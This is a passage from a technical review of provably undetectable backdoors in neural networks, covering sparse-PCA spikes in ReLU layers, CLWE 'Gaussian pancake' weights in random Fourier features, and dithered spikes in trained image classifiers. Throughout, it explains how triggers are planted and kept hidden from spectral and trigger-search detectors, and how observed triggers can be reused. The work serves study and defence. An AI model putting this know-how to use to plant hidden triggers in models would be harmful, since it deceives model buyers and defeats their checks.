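Further training doesn't make the backdoor easier to detect. If a distinguisher could detect it after the buyer had adjusted all the weights with a fast algorithm, a test for sparse PCA could make the same adjustment, run the distinguisher, and have the same advantage. This is an example of what Brennan and Bresler call data processing, the principle that applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. But the adjustment may stop the trigger from working. Goldwasser and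 colleagues leave open how far this backdoor could survive gradient descent, the usual method of step-by-step training.

The choice of s also affects how easily a tester can find it. If the dishonest trainer always used the same coordinates, a tester who knew the attack algorithm could check the variance along them. In the standard version of the hard problem, Brennan and Bresler draw the k coordinates uniformly at random and set each non-zero entry to 1/√k. The definition in the 2022 appendix requires only that s be sparse and have length 1, so it also allows entries of unequal size, which can make s much easier to find. If one entry carries half of the squared length, a spike with θ = 0.5 gives that coordinate a variance of 1.25, far above the noise maximum of about 1.06 in the example with d = n = 10,000. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Energy Profile Dependent Sample Complexity*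 (2025) describes a method that finds such a coordinate, then uses its covariances with the others to find the rest of s. When one entry carries a fixed share of the squared length, the method needs only about k log d data vectors instead of k² log d.

The reduction from sparse PCA to the network loses no advantage, but the one from planted clique to sparse PCA loses a little. Brennan and Bresler's procedure turns a graph into vectors whose distribution is within a small total variation distance δ of the intended one. A distinguisher with advantage a would therefore give a test for planted cliques with advantage at least a − δ. Since δ tends to zero as the problem grows, a distinguisher whose advantage stayed above a fixed positive value would contradict the planted clique conjecture.

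### The stated spike is too strong

The appendix includes a lemma on when the two weight distributions are indistinguishable. It assumes that the number of neurons is proportional to d and that k = d^α with α at most 1/2. It requires only θ = O(1) of θ, meaning θ stays below some constant. Read literally, this allows θ = 0.5 at every size. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Brennan and Bresler for the lemma, but Brennan and Bresler's theorem is narrower.

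When α is below 1/2, the coordinate-variance test refutes the literal version. With n proportional to d, the test's detection limit of k√(log d / n) becomes about d^(α − 1/2)√(log d). This tends to zero as d grows, so the test finds any constant spike once d is large enough. *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013) states the same limit as an upper bound on k of about √(n / log d), and d^α is below that bound in large networks.

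The problem can appear even at moderate sizes. With θ = 0.5, d = n = 10,000 and k = 10 (so α = 1/4), each planted coordinate has variance 1.05. A test that flags a layer when any sample variance exceeds 1.061 catches about 94 per cent of backdoored layers and flags 12 per cent of clean ones, an advantage of about 0.8. At d = n = 1,000,000, k is about 32 and each planted coordinate has variance 1.016, while the largest noise variance is about 1.007, so the advantage is close to 1.

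At α = 1/2, the coordinate test falls short by a logarithmic factor, but a spike of constant size θ still doesn't meet the definition of undetectability. For θ = 0.5 and n = d, a test that sums the squares of all the weights has an advantage of about 0.14, which doesn't shrink as the network grows. The advantage doesn't depend on k either, so a constant θ fails the definition at every sparsity.

Brennan and Bresler's result requires θ to be well below k/√(n log n) and k to be well below √n, with d at least n. When n is proportional to d, θ must therefore shrink faster than d^(α − 1/2)/√(log d). Keeping θ a fixed factor below the coordinate test's limit would not be enough. *Sparse PCA* (2020) explains that searches between that test and exhaustive search can detect a θ smaller by a factor of √t in time d^(O(t)), which is polynomial for every fixed t.

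Shrinking the spike repairs the undetectability argument, but the paper's guarantee then requires a longer trigger. For d = n = 10,000 and k = 10, setting θ to k/√(n log n) makes it about 0.033, so the condition λ > 1/θ requires a trigger at least 30 times as long as the input. The appendix describes the added vector as having length at most 1, but the formal claim always requires λ above 1 because θ is at most 1.

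### What the secret is still worth

The condition λ > 1/θ comes from the rough bound σ ≥ λθ. The exact formula for σ² shows that the spike also has some effect with shorter triggers. On inputs rescaled to length 1, the spike can raise the average from 0.40 to at most 0.40√(1 + θ), a rise of about 0.2θ for small θ. This rise must exceed the variation between ordinary inputs, about 0.58/√n, to change most answers. So θ must be above roughly 3/√n for the spike to be useful, and well below k/√(n log n) for it to be undetectable.

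For n = 10,000, these limits are 0.029 and 0.033 when k = 10, which leaves almost no room between them. When k = 100, they are 0.029 and 0.33, and a spike of 0.1 can raise the average by up to 0.019, a little over three times the ordinary variation. These figures are only a guide, because the hardness result is asymptotic and k = 100 is at the edge of the values it covers. The gap between the limits widens as k grows in larger networks, even though the rise in the average shrinks towards zero.

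An outsider who can read the weights but does not know the secret has an easier way to raise the output. Averaging the n weight vectors of a clean network gives a vector of length about √(d/n), because the random entries do not cancel exactly. Moving an input a distance λ in this direction adds about λ√(d/n) to the average of the inner products ⟨g, x⟩. ReLU never makes a number smaller, so for d = n and λ = 2 the average activation is at least about 2. The Gaussian formula gives 2.2, compared with 1.06 for the secret trigger of the same length. The method works just as well on a backdoored network.

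This comparison favours the outsider in one respect, since the outsider may change every coordinate and the secret trigger changes only k. But an outsider who uses only the 100 largest of the average weight vector's 10,000 entries still reaches about 1.21. The backdoor's strength, measured by its own trigger, is therefore below one in this example, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa found for the periodic construction. In larger networks, the secret trigger can outperform an outsider who changes only k coordinates, but not one who may change all of them, because that outsider's gain stays constant when n is proportional to d, while θ has to shrink.

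### Reusing an observed trigger

An observer who sees both an applicant's original data x and the triggered version x + λs can subtract x to get λs, then divide by its length to get s. The observer can then add the same vector to any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the backdoor "highly replicable." In the loan example, the first customer to buy a trigger could resell it.

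The observer may not need the original input to find the altered coordinates. With d = 10,000, k = 100 and λ = 2, the trigger adds 0.2 to each of 100 coordinates, assuming the non-zero entries of s are positive. An evenly spread ordinary input of length 1 has entries of size about 0.01, so the altered coordinates stand out. If ordinary inputs have a few large entries, comparing two triggered inputs from different applicants would help, because both would have large entries at the altered coordinates.

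One observed pair also lets the buyer detect the backdoor from the weights. The buyer can compute the inner product of each weight vector with s and check whether the variance of the results is close to 1 or to 1 + θ. This takes about as long as running the network on one input.

The trainer could try to protect s by selling triggers that use only half of its non-zero entries. This halves the extra variance that the trigger exploits, and still reveals many of the other entries. In the example with k = 100 and θ = 0.5, an observer who knows 50 of the planted coordinates can combine them into one direction and measure its covariance with each remaining coordinate. For the other 50 planted coordinates, this covariance is about 0.035, three times the sampling error. A cutoff at 0.035 finds about 25 of them, along with about eight false ones. Adding these to the known set makes the rest easier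 to find.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a stronger property, non-replicability, by comparing two attackers who both have the model, one of whom can also request triggered versions of any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples make that attacker at most negligibly better at producing a new adversarial example. Their signature-based backdoor has this property because each signature is valid only for a particular input, so copying it to another input does not activate the backdoor. However, someone who reads the weights can detect this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

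## A hidden periodic signal in random Fourier features

A variance spike weak enough to stay hidden is of little use to the person who planted it. The main white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this problem by hiding a pattern that leaves the variance almost unchanged. The weights fall into evenly spaced bands along the planted direction, so a single shift of the input reverses the sign of every activation in the layer, which reverses the classification.

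### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a way to learn curved decision boundaries with a linear method that takes little compute. The trainer draws n weight vectors from N(0, I), as in the ReLU network, and gives each neuron a random phase b between 0 and 1. A neuron with weights g and phase b has the activation cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)). The cosine completes a full cycle whenever ⟨g, x⟩ grows by 1, so only the fractional part of ⟨g, x⟩ + b matters. The trainer then fits one output weight per neuron, using any method for training a linear classifier. The network's score is the weighted sum of the activations, and its label is the sign of the score.

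The correlation between the activations of two inputs a distance r apart is e^(−2π²r²), which is 0.82 at a distance of 0.1, 0.17 at 0.3 and 0.007 at 0.5. Nearby inputs therefore get similar scores, while inputs more than about 0.5 apart have almost unrelated activations. The method can learn only if the trainer scales the data so that similar examples lie within a few tenths of each other.

### Continuous learning with errors

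The hidden pattern comes from learning with errors (LWE), a problem in cryptography. A solver receives many random vectors of whole numbers, along with the inner product of each with a secret vector. Each inner product has a small error added and is given modulo some number q, meaning only as the remainder after division by q. Gaussian elimination would recover the secret quickly if there were no errors, but no known fast algorithm can recover it when there are.

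Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with Gaussian ones. In continuous learning with errors (CLWE), each sample consists of a vector y drawn from N(0, I) and a number

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret unit vector, γ sets the frequency of the signal, and e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. "Mod 1" means that only the fractional part is kept. The task is to tell these samples from ones in which z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1.

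A backdoor needs only the weight vectors y, not the accompanying z. Keeping only the samples whose z is close to a chosen value leaves vectors for which γ⟨y, s⟩ is always close to a whole number plus that value. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to s, about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick, and within each layer they are distributed like ordinary Gaussian vectors. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Bruna and colleagues chose z near 0 and proved that the pancakes are as hard to detect as CLWE. Goldwasser and colleagues chose z near 1/2, and the same proof works for that value.

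### How one shift flips every cosine

The dishonest trainer draws the weight vectors from the pancake distribution and does everything else honestly. The trigger is the vector γs, which the attacker adds to the input. For every neuron's weight vector g, ⟨g, γs⟩ is close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5, so the trigger shifts the cosine by a whole number of cycles plus about half a cycle, which approximately flips its sign.

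If a neuron has ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1, its activation is cos(0.2π), or 0.81. If the trigger adds 3.5 to that sum, the activation becomes cos(7.2π), or −0.81. If it adds 3.52 because of noise, the activation is −0.73, which is still close to −0.81. Since every activation changes sign, so does the score. The trigger can therefore raise or lower the score, whereas the one for the ReLU network could only raise the output.

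The small errors could still add up to more than the score itself. If the vector of output weights has length 1, the total error is at most √n times the largest error in any activation. For n = 10,000 and a score of at least 0.1, having every ⟨g, γs⟩ within 0.0001 of a half-integer keeps the total error below the score. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training never leaves the score of an allowed input extremely close to zero, and they choose the noise small enough for that margin. The guarantee covers only inputs that have such a margin.

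### Why spectral tests miss the signal

Anyone who knows s can easily detect the pattern by checking whether the numbers ⟨g, γs⟩ are close to half-integers. This takes one inner product per neuron, and a clean network fails the check at once. The largest-eigenvalue test, which finds a strong variance spike, reveals almost nothing about the pattern. The bands lie symmetrically under a bell curve, and when there are many of them, the weights moved slightly outwards balance those moved slightly inwards, so the variance barely changes.

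For a frequency γ, the variance along s differs from 1 by roughly e^(−2π²γ²), ignoring a multiplying factor. With γ = 20, the value the construction uses for k = 100, the difference is less than 10^−3000. A tester would need an impractically large number of neurons to detect it. Bruna and colleagues use the same fact in an algorithm that solves CLWE from the covariance matrix in time exponential in γ². The algorithm is fast only when γ is at most about √(log d).

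The failure of this test is, by itself, weak evidence that CLWE is hard. If β were zero, the variance would be just as close to 1, but Bruna and colleagues show that a classic lattice algorithm called LLL solves CLWE quickly in that case. Their lower bound is also limited evidence, because it covers only one family of methods, statistical query algorithms. CLWE's link to lattice problems is a stronger reason to believe it is hard.

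### The theorem and its basis in lattices

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, which form a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves both of two lattice problems, GapSVP and SIVP, in the worst case. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length or longer than that length by some polynomial factor. SIVP is the problem of finding a full set of independent lattice vectors at most a polynomial factor longer than the shortest possible set.

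Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm for CLWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for these problems on every lattice, provided γ is at least 2√d and β is not too small. This is a better foundation than planted clique, where hardness on random inputs has to be assumed directly. A tester who could detect the backdoor in random weights could also solve these problems on the hardest lattices with a quantum computer.

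A trigger of length 2√d would be long, so Goldwasser and colleagues shorten it by planting the pancakes in only k randomly chosen coordinates and filling the others with independent Gaussian numbers. The trigger then changes k coordinates and has length 2√k. Their theorem allows k to be d^(1/c) for any fixed whole number c. For d = 10,000 and c = 2, the trigger changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. The backdoor is white-box undetectable under the lattice assumption, by the same argument as for the ReLU network. An efficient distinguisher's advantage is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial, whereas for sparse PCA it is only guaranteed to tend to zero.

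Sparsity has a different role here than in sparse PCA. It makes the trigger smaller, but the hardness in the proof comes from a lattice problem in k dimensions, not d. With d = 10,000 and c = 4, k is only 10, and lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy. A tester would still have to find the ten coordinates, but the hardness result doesn't include the difficulty of that search.

*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a direct reduction from ordinary LWE to continuous LWE, so continuous LWE is also hard if lattice problems are hard for classical computers. The paper also proves hardness for sparse secrets at much lower frequencies. If LWE takes nearly exponential time, γ need only be slightly larger than √(log d), which is close to the limit set by the covariance algorithm. Since γ is also the length of the trigger, a backdoor with a sparse secret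 could use a much shorter trigger.

### The lattice assumption in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than earlier methods as the lattices grow. It applies to structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes cryptosystems more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the speedup requires a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of extremely large degree.

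CLWE has no such structure. The reduction of Bruna and colleagues covers arbitrary lattices, and a fast method for a special family does not make the others easier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of those systems. The panel also mentions classical attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these too concern structured lattices.

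Even if the new algorithm were extended to all lattices, it would not strictly contradict the 2022 assumption, because it takes more than polynomial time: N^(O(log N)) for a fixed number of structured components of degree N. The theorem would still hold, but the protection for a network of realistic size could become much weaker.

An earlier claim would have been more damaging. In *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, Simon (2026) announced a method that would solve both LWE and approximate shortest-vector problems on general lattices, which would have made the quantum assumption false. But fprox answered "No!" in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* and linked to a refutation in the proof-checking language Lean. Simon posted a revised draft in October, but the critics did not withdraw their result. Even if the claim had been right, the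 classical reduction of Gupte and colleagues could still have supported undetectability against ordinary computers.

### The 2026 implementation

Goldwasser and colleagues gave no implementation. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built one in Python with two standard numerical libraries. They wrote two programs for sampling the weights, one approximate and one exact, and checked the exact one against the formula for the pancake distribution.

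Collins and colleagues' main test used inputs with 64 coordinates, 10 of them planted, and 1,200 neurons trained on 6,000 examples. The backdoored classifier was right on 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs and a clean one on 68.4 per cent, so neither was very accurate. The trigger at first flipped only 87 per cent of labels, and they traced the failures to inner products that were not close enough to half-integers. The bound on the total error was about 3.5, far too large for a typical score. After they tightened the spacing to bring the bound down to about 0.035, the trigger flipped 99.8 per cent of labels with the approximate program and 99.9 per cent with the exact one.

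They then looked for signs of the backdoor with six tests:

- Three tests examined the weights. Two compared them with a normal distribution, and the third counted eigenvalues outside the range expected from noise.
- Three tests examined behaviour on ordinary inputs: the distribution of scores, the share of each label, and the spread of the classifier's confidence.

None of the tests showed a significant difference at the 5 per cent level. Collins and colleagues repeated one weight test and one behaviour test on networks with 64 to 128 input coordinates, 5 to 40 of them planted, and again found no significant difference. With the tighter spacing, the trigger flipped at least 99.9 per cent of labels at every size, and the weight test still showed no significant difference.

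These results show that the construction is easy to build and that the trigger works, but they provide little evidence about whether the construction is hard to detect. Even with only 5 planted coordinates, the variance formula gives a deviation below 10^−160, so the eigenvalue test could not have found it. A lattice algorithm or a direct search for the secret would have been a more informative test. With 5 planted coordinates out of 64, there are only about 7.6 million possible supports, and each leaves a five-dimensional search. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the sizes for convenience and did not check them against any known hardness threshold.

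Two of their interpretations also need correcting. They compared two clean models to check that the tests were sensitive enough, and again found no difference. This comparison measures false alarms; testing sensitivity would require a model with a flaw that the tests ought to catch. They also expected detection to become easier as the share of planted coordinates grew, but the proof suggests it becomes harder, because more planted coordinates mean a lattice problem in more dimensions.

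The study did not test detectors that choose their queries based on earlier answers. It also did not determine whether the backdoor survives further training or a defence that averages the output over noisy copies of the input.

### What an outsider can do without the secret

Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that an efficient outsider can outperform the holder of this backdoor's secret, so the backdoor's strength is below one. The passage includes no calculation, and the paper's formal definition of strength concerns pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs, not flipped labels. A natural measure for label flips is how far each party has to move the input.

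By this measure, the activation formula alone makes the objection convincing. A shift of length 0.5 in a random direction leaves a correlation of only 0.007 between the old and new activations. The new label is then close to a coin toss, and an outsider with a copy of the model can try another direction if one fails. If the attempts are roughly independent, ten of them would leave about one input in a thousand unflipped. The secret trigger in the example with k = 100 has length 20, 40 times the length of this random shift.

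Limiting the number of altered coordinates does not help the holder of the secret either. The correlation depends only on the length of the shift, so changing a single coordinate by 0.5 scrambles the activations as much as any other shift of length 0.5. An outsider who reads the weights can do even better by calculating the direction in which the score changes fastest.

In experiments by Collins and colleagues, a random fake trigger flipped between 49 and 50 per cent of labels, so an outsider who can check the result needs about two guesses on average to flip a label. Collins and colleagues took the figure as evidence that the backdoor works only with the right key, and only the right key does flip nearly every label.

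A shorter trigger would not solve the problem. The factor e^(−2π²γ²) that hides the signal from the covariance test is also the correlation that remains after any shift of length γ. If the trigger is long enough to make this factor negligible, a random shift of the same length scrambles the activations. Gupte and colleagues allow low frequencies, which narrow the gap between the two parties but cannot reverse it, because γ still has to grow with d while a shift of 0.5 is still enough for the outsider.

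This also weakens the link to certified robustness. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their theorem covers methods that train the output weights to be robust. These methods protect against small changes in the activations, but a shift of 0.5 replaces nearly all the activations. A clean classifier of this kind therefore already has adversarial examples much closer to its inputs than the triggered inputs are, so the backdoor does not make a robust classifier vulnerable.

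The undetectability theorem still holds, and the secret is still useful when the outsider has no copy of the model, a case the strength measure leaves out. A loan applicant usually has no copy and may get only one attempt, so a random change succeeds about half the time. The holder of the secret can sell that applicant a fixed shift that is almost certain to reverse the decision, without knowing what the decision would have been.

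This advantage lasts only while the shift stays secret. As with the ReLU backdoor, anyone who has one original application and its altered version can find the shift. Collins and colleagues add that someone with a log of inputs might notice the same shift recurring.

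## A sparse direction added to trained image classifiers

Both white-box constructions from 2022 need a layer of random weights, which few deployed classifiers have. Choudhary and colleagues extend the sparse PCA approach to trained image classifiers by adding Gaussian noise to some of the weight vectors and hiding a sparse direction in the noise. Their undetectability argument is short and sound for a single layer, but the models they tested have spikes hundreds of times stronger than it allows.

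### The changed weights

An image classifier usually has two parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called a representation. One or more fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every number, then turn the representation into logits. The attack leaves the encoder unchanged and changes only some neurons in the fully connected layers. Each neuron's weight vector is a column of the layer's weight matrix, so Choudhary and colleagues speak of changed columns.

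A changed column has the form

w + σz + σ√θ·g·s.

Here w is the trained weight vector, and z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, so σz is dither with standard deviation σ in each entry. The planted direction s is the same for all changed columns in the layer, and g is a standard normal number drawn separately for each column. Without the last term, the only change to the column is dither. Apart from the fixed w and the scale σ, this is the spiked covariance model from sparse PCA, but n is now the number of changed columns, not the number of neurons in the layer. In the experiments, n is at most 39.

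The trigger is a change to the image that moves the representation a distance λ along s. Each changed column adds λσ√θ·g to its neuron's sum, plus a random amount from the dither. In the last layer, the target label's column has the largest g, so its logit rises most. In an earlier layer, the neurons with the largest positive g are where the next layer's planted direction has its non-zero entries, so their raised activations pass the signal to that layer.

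### When the signal passes through a layer

The propagation theorem concerns a single ReLU layer. It assumes that s is orthogonal to both the clean representation and the trained columns, and that each changed neuron is active on clean inputs with probability at least c₀. When a neuron's sum increases, its output rises by the same amount if it is already active, and can't fall if it is inactive because it is already zero.

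From these two facts, Choudhary and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average increase along the next layer's direction. If k′ neurons have positive g, averaging their bound over the random multiples gives about

0.8·λσ√k′·(c₀√θ − 1).

The −1 comes from treating the dither as if it always counteracted the signal. The bound is positive only when θ exceeds 1/c₀², which is 4 for neurons active half the time and 100 for neurons active a tenth of the time. The theorem describes an average over the dither and doesn't guarantee that any given image changes its label.

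Only one of the three tested networks, a small convolutional network called ConvNet, has a changed ReLU layer. The other two, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), have a single fully connected layer that outputs the logits directly. The assumption about active neurons is weakest for ConvNet. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a tenth of its changed neurons are active on at most 1.1 per cent of test images. With c₀ = 0.011, the bound is positive only for θ above about 8,300. The trigger still works on 99.5 per cent of these images, so the theorem explains little of its success, partly because the bound leaves out neurons that the trigger switches on.

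Eggen and colleagues object that the proof relies on ReLU, while many modern networks use smoother activation functions. This limits the propagation theorem, but the reduction from sparse PCA does not use the activation function.

### The reduction and the role of the dither

The reduction follows the one for the random ReLU network of Goldwasser and colleagues, except that the tester multiplies the n sparse PCA data vectors by σ and adds them to n columns of a trained layer. The resulting model has exactly the dithered distribution under the null hypothesis and the backdoored one under the planted hypothesis, so a fast distinguisher would again give an equally good test for sparse PCA. The trained weights are constants in this argument, so they can have any distribution, and the distinguisher may even know them. Without the dither, someone who knew the weights could subtract them from a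 single changed column and read off s. For this layer, the theorem requires θ to be of smaller order than k√(log d / n).

Choudhary and colleagues show that the dithered model keeps the original's labels, assuming that the original classifies nearly all ordinary inputs by a clear margin and that the dither moves every logit by less than half that margin. In their tests, the dithered models agreed with the originals on 97.2 to 99.97 per cent of images, and average accuracy never changed by more than 0.24 percentage points.

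The claim that dither cannot create a backdoor covers every possible trigger, but the margin assumption does not apply to triggered images, because they do not come from the ordinary data. The experiments test only one trigger per model, the one made for the backdoored version. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the original ConvNet assigns the target label to 28.6 per cent of images with this trigger, and the dithered ConvNet does so for 29.0 per cent. The results for the other networks and datasets are just as close. The dither therefore probably does not create the attacker's own backdoor, but a lemma about all triggers would need a stronger assumption.

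Eggen and colleagues' objection that the dithered model's weights are artificial applies even if the model is harmless. The theorem rules out an efficient detector that catches the backdoor and accepts every harmless model, but an efficient detector might still catch the backdoor if it is allowed to reject harmless models with dither.

### Results on nine combinations

Choudhary and colleagues tested the three networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds. The table gives average percentages, and its last column shows trigger success after 20 passes of further training on clean images.

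| Images | Network | Accuracy, dither only | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success | Trigger success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 | above 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | above 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
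| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack is most reliable on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs, the trigger's success rate has a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points across seeds, so an average of 60.8 per cent includes both strong and weak backdoors.

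Most of the success comes from the changed weights. In the original models, the same triggers send less than 3 per cent of images to the target label in six of the nine combinations. The exceptions are ConvNet on SVHN (28.6 per cent), ViT on CIFAR-10 (18.6 per cent) and ConvNet on GTSRB (11.6 per cent). This comparison doesn't measure backdoor strength, because it applies the attacker's trigger to a clean model. Choudhary and colleagues did not test how often an outsider with a copy of the backdoored model could succeed by searching for a different change to each image.

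The fine-tuning test adjusts only the fully connected layers, using a clean sample about 1 per cent the size of the training set. Its effect varies by model and dataset. ConvNet keeps its backdoor on CIFAR-10 but loses nearly all of it on GTSRB. On all three datasets, ResNet-18 loses more than half of its trigger success, while ViT keeps most of it.

Accuracy recovers much faster than the backdoor disappears. ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 74.1 to 79.1 per cent after one pass through about 500 images, while its trigger still works more than 99 per cent of the time. A buyer who judged the repair by accuracy would wrongly conclude that it had worked. But the jump could be a warning sign, since a fully trained classifier would not normally gain five points from so few extra images. Choudhary and colleagues did not examine this.

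### What the three detectors can show

Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors that search for triggers and report a mean advantage for each: 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, which looks for changes to the image; 0.01 for FeatureRE, which works on the network's internal features; and 0.21 for UNICORN, which combines the two. The overall mean is 0.12. Each figure is an average of absolute differences, calculated from only ten backdoored and ten dithered models per combination.

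With samples this small, a detector that flagged 30 per cent of both kinds of model would still show an average absolute difference of about 0.16 by chance, so the figure for Neural Cleanse is no better than guessing. Across all nine combinations, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 dithered ones.

FeatureRE flagged every model in two of the nine combinations and no models in six others. Its failure therefore provides little evidence that the backdoor is well hidden.

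UNICORN flagged 28 of 90 backdoored models and 15 of 90 dithered ones. This difference would be somewhat unusual by chance, so UNICORN may have a small real ability to tell the two apart. Most of the difference comes from ResNet-18 on SVHN, where the counts are 9 and 4 out of 10, and ViT on GTSRB, where they are 5 and 0.

The comparison also omits the original, undithered models. Choudhary and colleagues argue that an advantage against the dithered models carries over to the originals because both give almost the same labels. This is true of a detector that uses only labels, but one that reads the weights or follows gradients could react to the dither itself.

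None of the three detectors tests the weights for extra variance along a direction, for example by computing their largest eigenvalue. Choudhary and colleagues consider a detector built for their attack unnecessary because the theorem covers every efficient detector. That reasoning holds only if the tested models meet the theorem's conditions.

### A spike far above the limit

In the appendix, the ratio θ/k ranges from 128 to 512 for ConvNet, from 419 to 1,164 for ResNet-18 and from 337 to 660 for ViT. The theorem requires this ratio to be much smaller than √(log d / n). For ResNet-18, with d = 512 and ten changed columns, that limit is about 0.8, so the ratio is roughly 500 to 1,500 times the limit. Choudhary and colleagues list ten changed columns even for the traffic sign data, which has 43 classes. If all 43 columns changed, the limit would be about half as large.

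They reply with an asymptotic argument, concluding that the values are compatible with the theorem because θ/k shows no systematic increase with d across the three networks. But the theorem requires θ/k to become small compared with √(log d / n), which grows extremely slowly with d. If θ/k stayed at 419 with ten changed columns, the two would be equal only when d reached about 10^762,000.

Their figures also let us calculate how visible the spike is. With k = 22, the smallest θ for ResNet-18 is about 9,200. Suppose a distinguisher subtracts the original weights from the ten changed columns, divides by σ and sums the squares of all 5,120 entries. Dither alone gives a total of about 5,120, with a standard deviation of about 100. The spike adds 92,000 on average, so this test would almost never be wrong.

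Testing the largest eigenvalue would work too. The limit of this test, √(d/n), is about 7 here, and the spike is more than a thousand times stronger. By the theorem Ding and colleagues recount for this test, the leading eigenvector also begins to align with the planted direction once the spike passes the limit. At this strength it would match s almost exactly. Choudhary and colleagues use a similar calculation to recover s when they check their assumptions, but they subtract the dithered weights, which a defender would not have.

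The tested models are not undetectable by the theorem's definition, because it allows the distinguisher to know the original weights. Detecting the backdoor is harder for a buyer who has only the suspicious copy. Eggen and colleagues explain that training also produces large eigenvalues, so an unusual one may reflect a learned feature. But if the attacker altered a public model, the buyer may be able to download the original and subtract its weights.

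A weaker spike would not bring these layers within the known hardness results either. Brennan and Bresler cover two ranges. In one, k is well below √n, which is about 3 for ten changed columns. In the other, k is well above √n, but d is at most proportional to n and θ tends to zero. With d = 512, k = 22 and n = 10, ResNet-18 fits neither. A weak spike in ten columns could still be hard to find, but largely because there are so few data vectors rather than because of the computational hardness that the theorem relies on.

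### Why the trigger needs such a strong spike

The dither has to leave the labels unchanged, while the trigger has to be strong enough to change them. In the dithered ResNet-18, the dither moves no logit by more than about 0.3 on 99 per cent of images, which suggests that a typical change to a single logit is about 0.1. The average margin between the top two logits is at least 6.6.

If the trigger moves the representation along s by as much as the representation's own length, the spike raises the target logit by about 0.15√θ, because the largest of ten random multiples is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. At the theorem's limit for this layer, θ = 17, the increase is about 0.6, far too little to overcome a typical margin. At θ = 9,200 it is about 14. This estimate is rough because Choudhary and colleagues do not report the distance λ, but it shows why their experiments might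 need spikes in the thousands. In theory the problem shrinks as d grows, because the theorem then allows stronger spikes.

The strong spike also affects images without a trigger. The propagation theorem assumes that clean representations have no component along s, but in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this component averages 27 per cent of the representation's length. The spike therefore moves a typical logit by two to four units, enough to change some labels. In ViT the component is about 15 per cent, and the spike moves a typical logit by only about 1, against an average margin of 12. These figures fit the measured accuracy losses of 8.5 points for ResNet-18 and 0.2 for ViT.

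These accuracy losses suggest a simple detector. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86.8 per cent with dither alone and 78.3 per cent with the backdoor, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.6 and 4.3 points. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, a test that flags any model below 85.5 per cent would catch about 95 per cent of backdoored models and flag 2 per cent of those with dither alone, giving an advantage of 0.93. Choudhary and colleagues did not run this test. It is efficient and uses only labelled images, which their game gives the distinguisher, so it is a second sign that these models fall outside the theorem.

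The accuracy test would do much worse on ViT, where accuracy hardly changes. It also requires the defender to know how accurate a model without a backdoor should be. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar classifier with 78 per cent accuracy may assume that it is just mediocre.

### What one layer reveals about the next

For several layers, the proof changes one layer at a time. It starts with dither in every layer, then adds the spike to the first layer, the second, and so on. If each step gives a distinguisher a vanishing advantage and the number of layers is fixed, the total advantage also vanishes.

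The difficulty is that each layer's planted direction depends on the layer before it. A test for sparse PCA has to build the earlier layers and insert the data vectors in the next one. In a real backdoored model, the earlier layer's random multiples determine which entries of the next direction are non-zero. The unknown direction in the data has no such connection to the layers the test builds, so the resulting model has the wrong distribution.

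Choudhary and colleagues reply that nobody can exploit the connection efficiently. They argue that a distinguisher would have to recover the earlier layer's planted direction, which is at least as hard as detecting it, and then rank the multiples despite the noise from the dither. This argument shows only that one way of working out the next direction exactly is hard, so the earlier layer might still reveal something useful about that direction.

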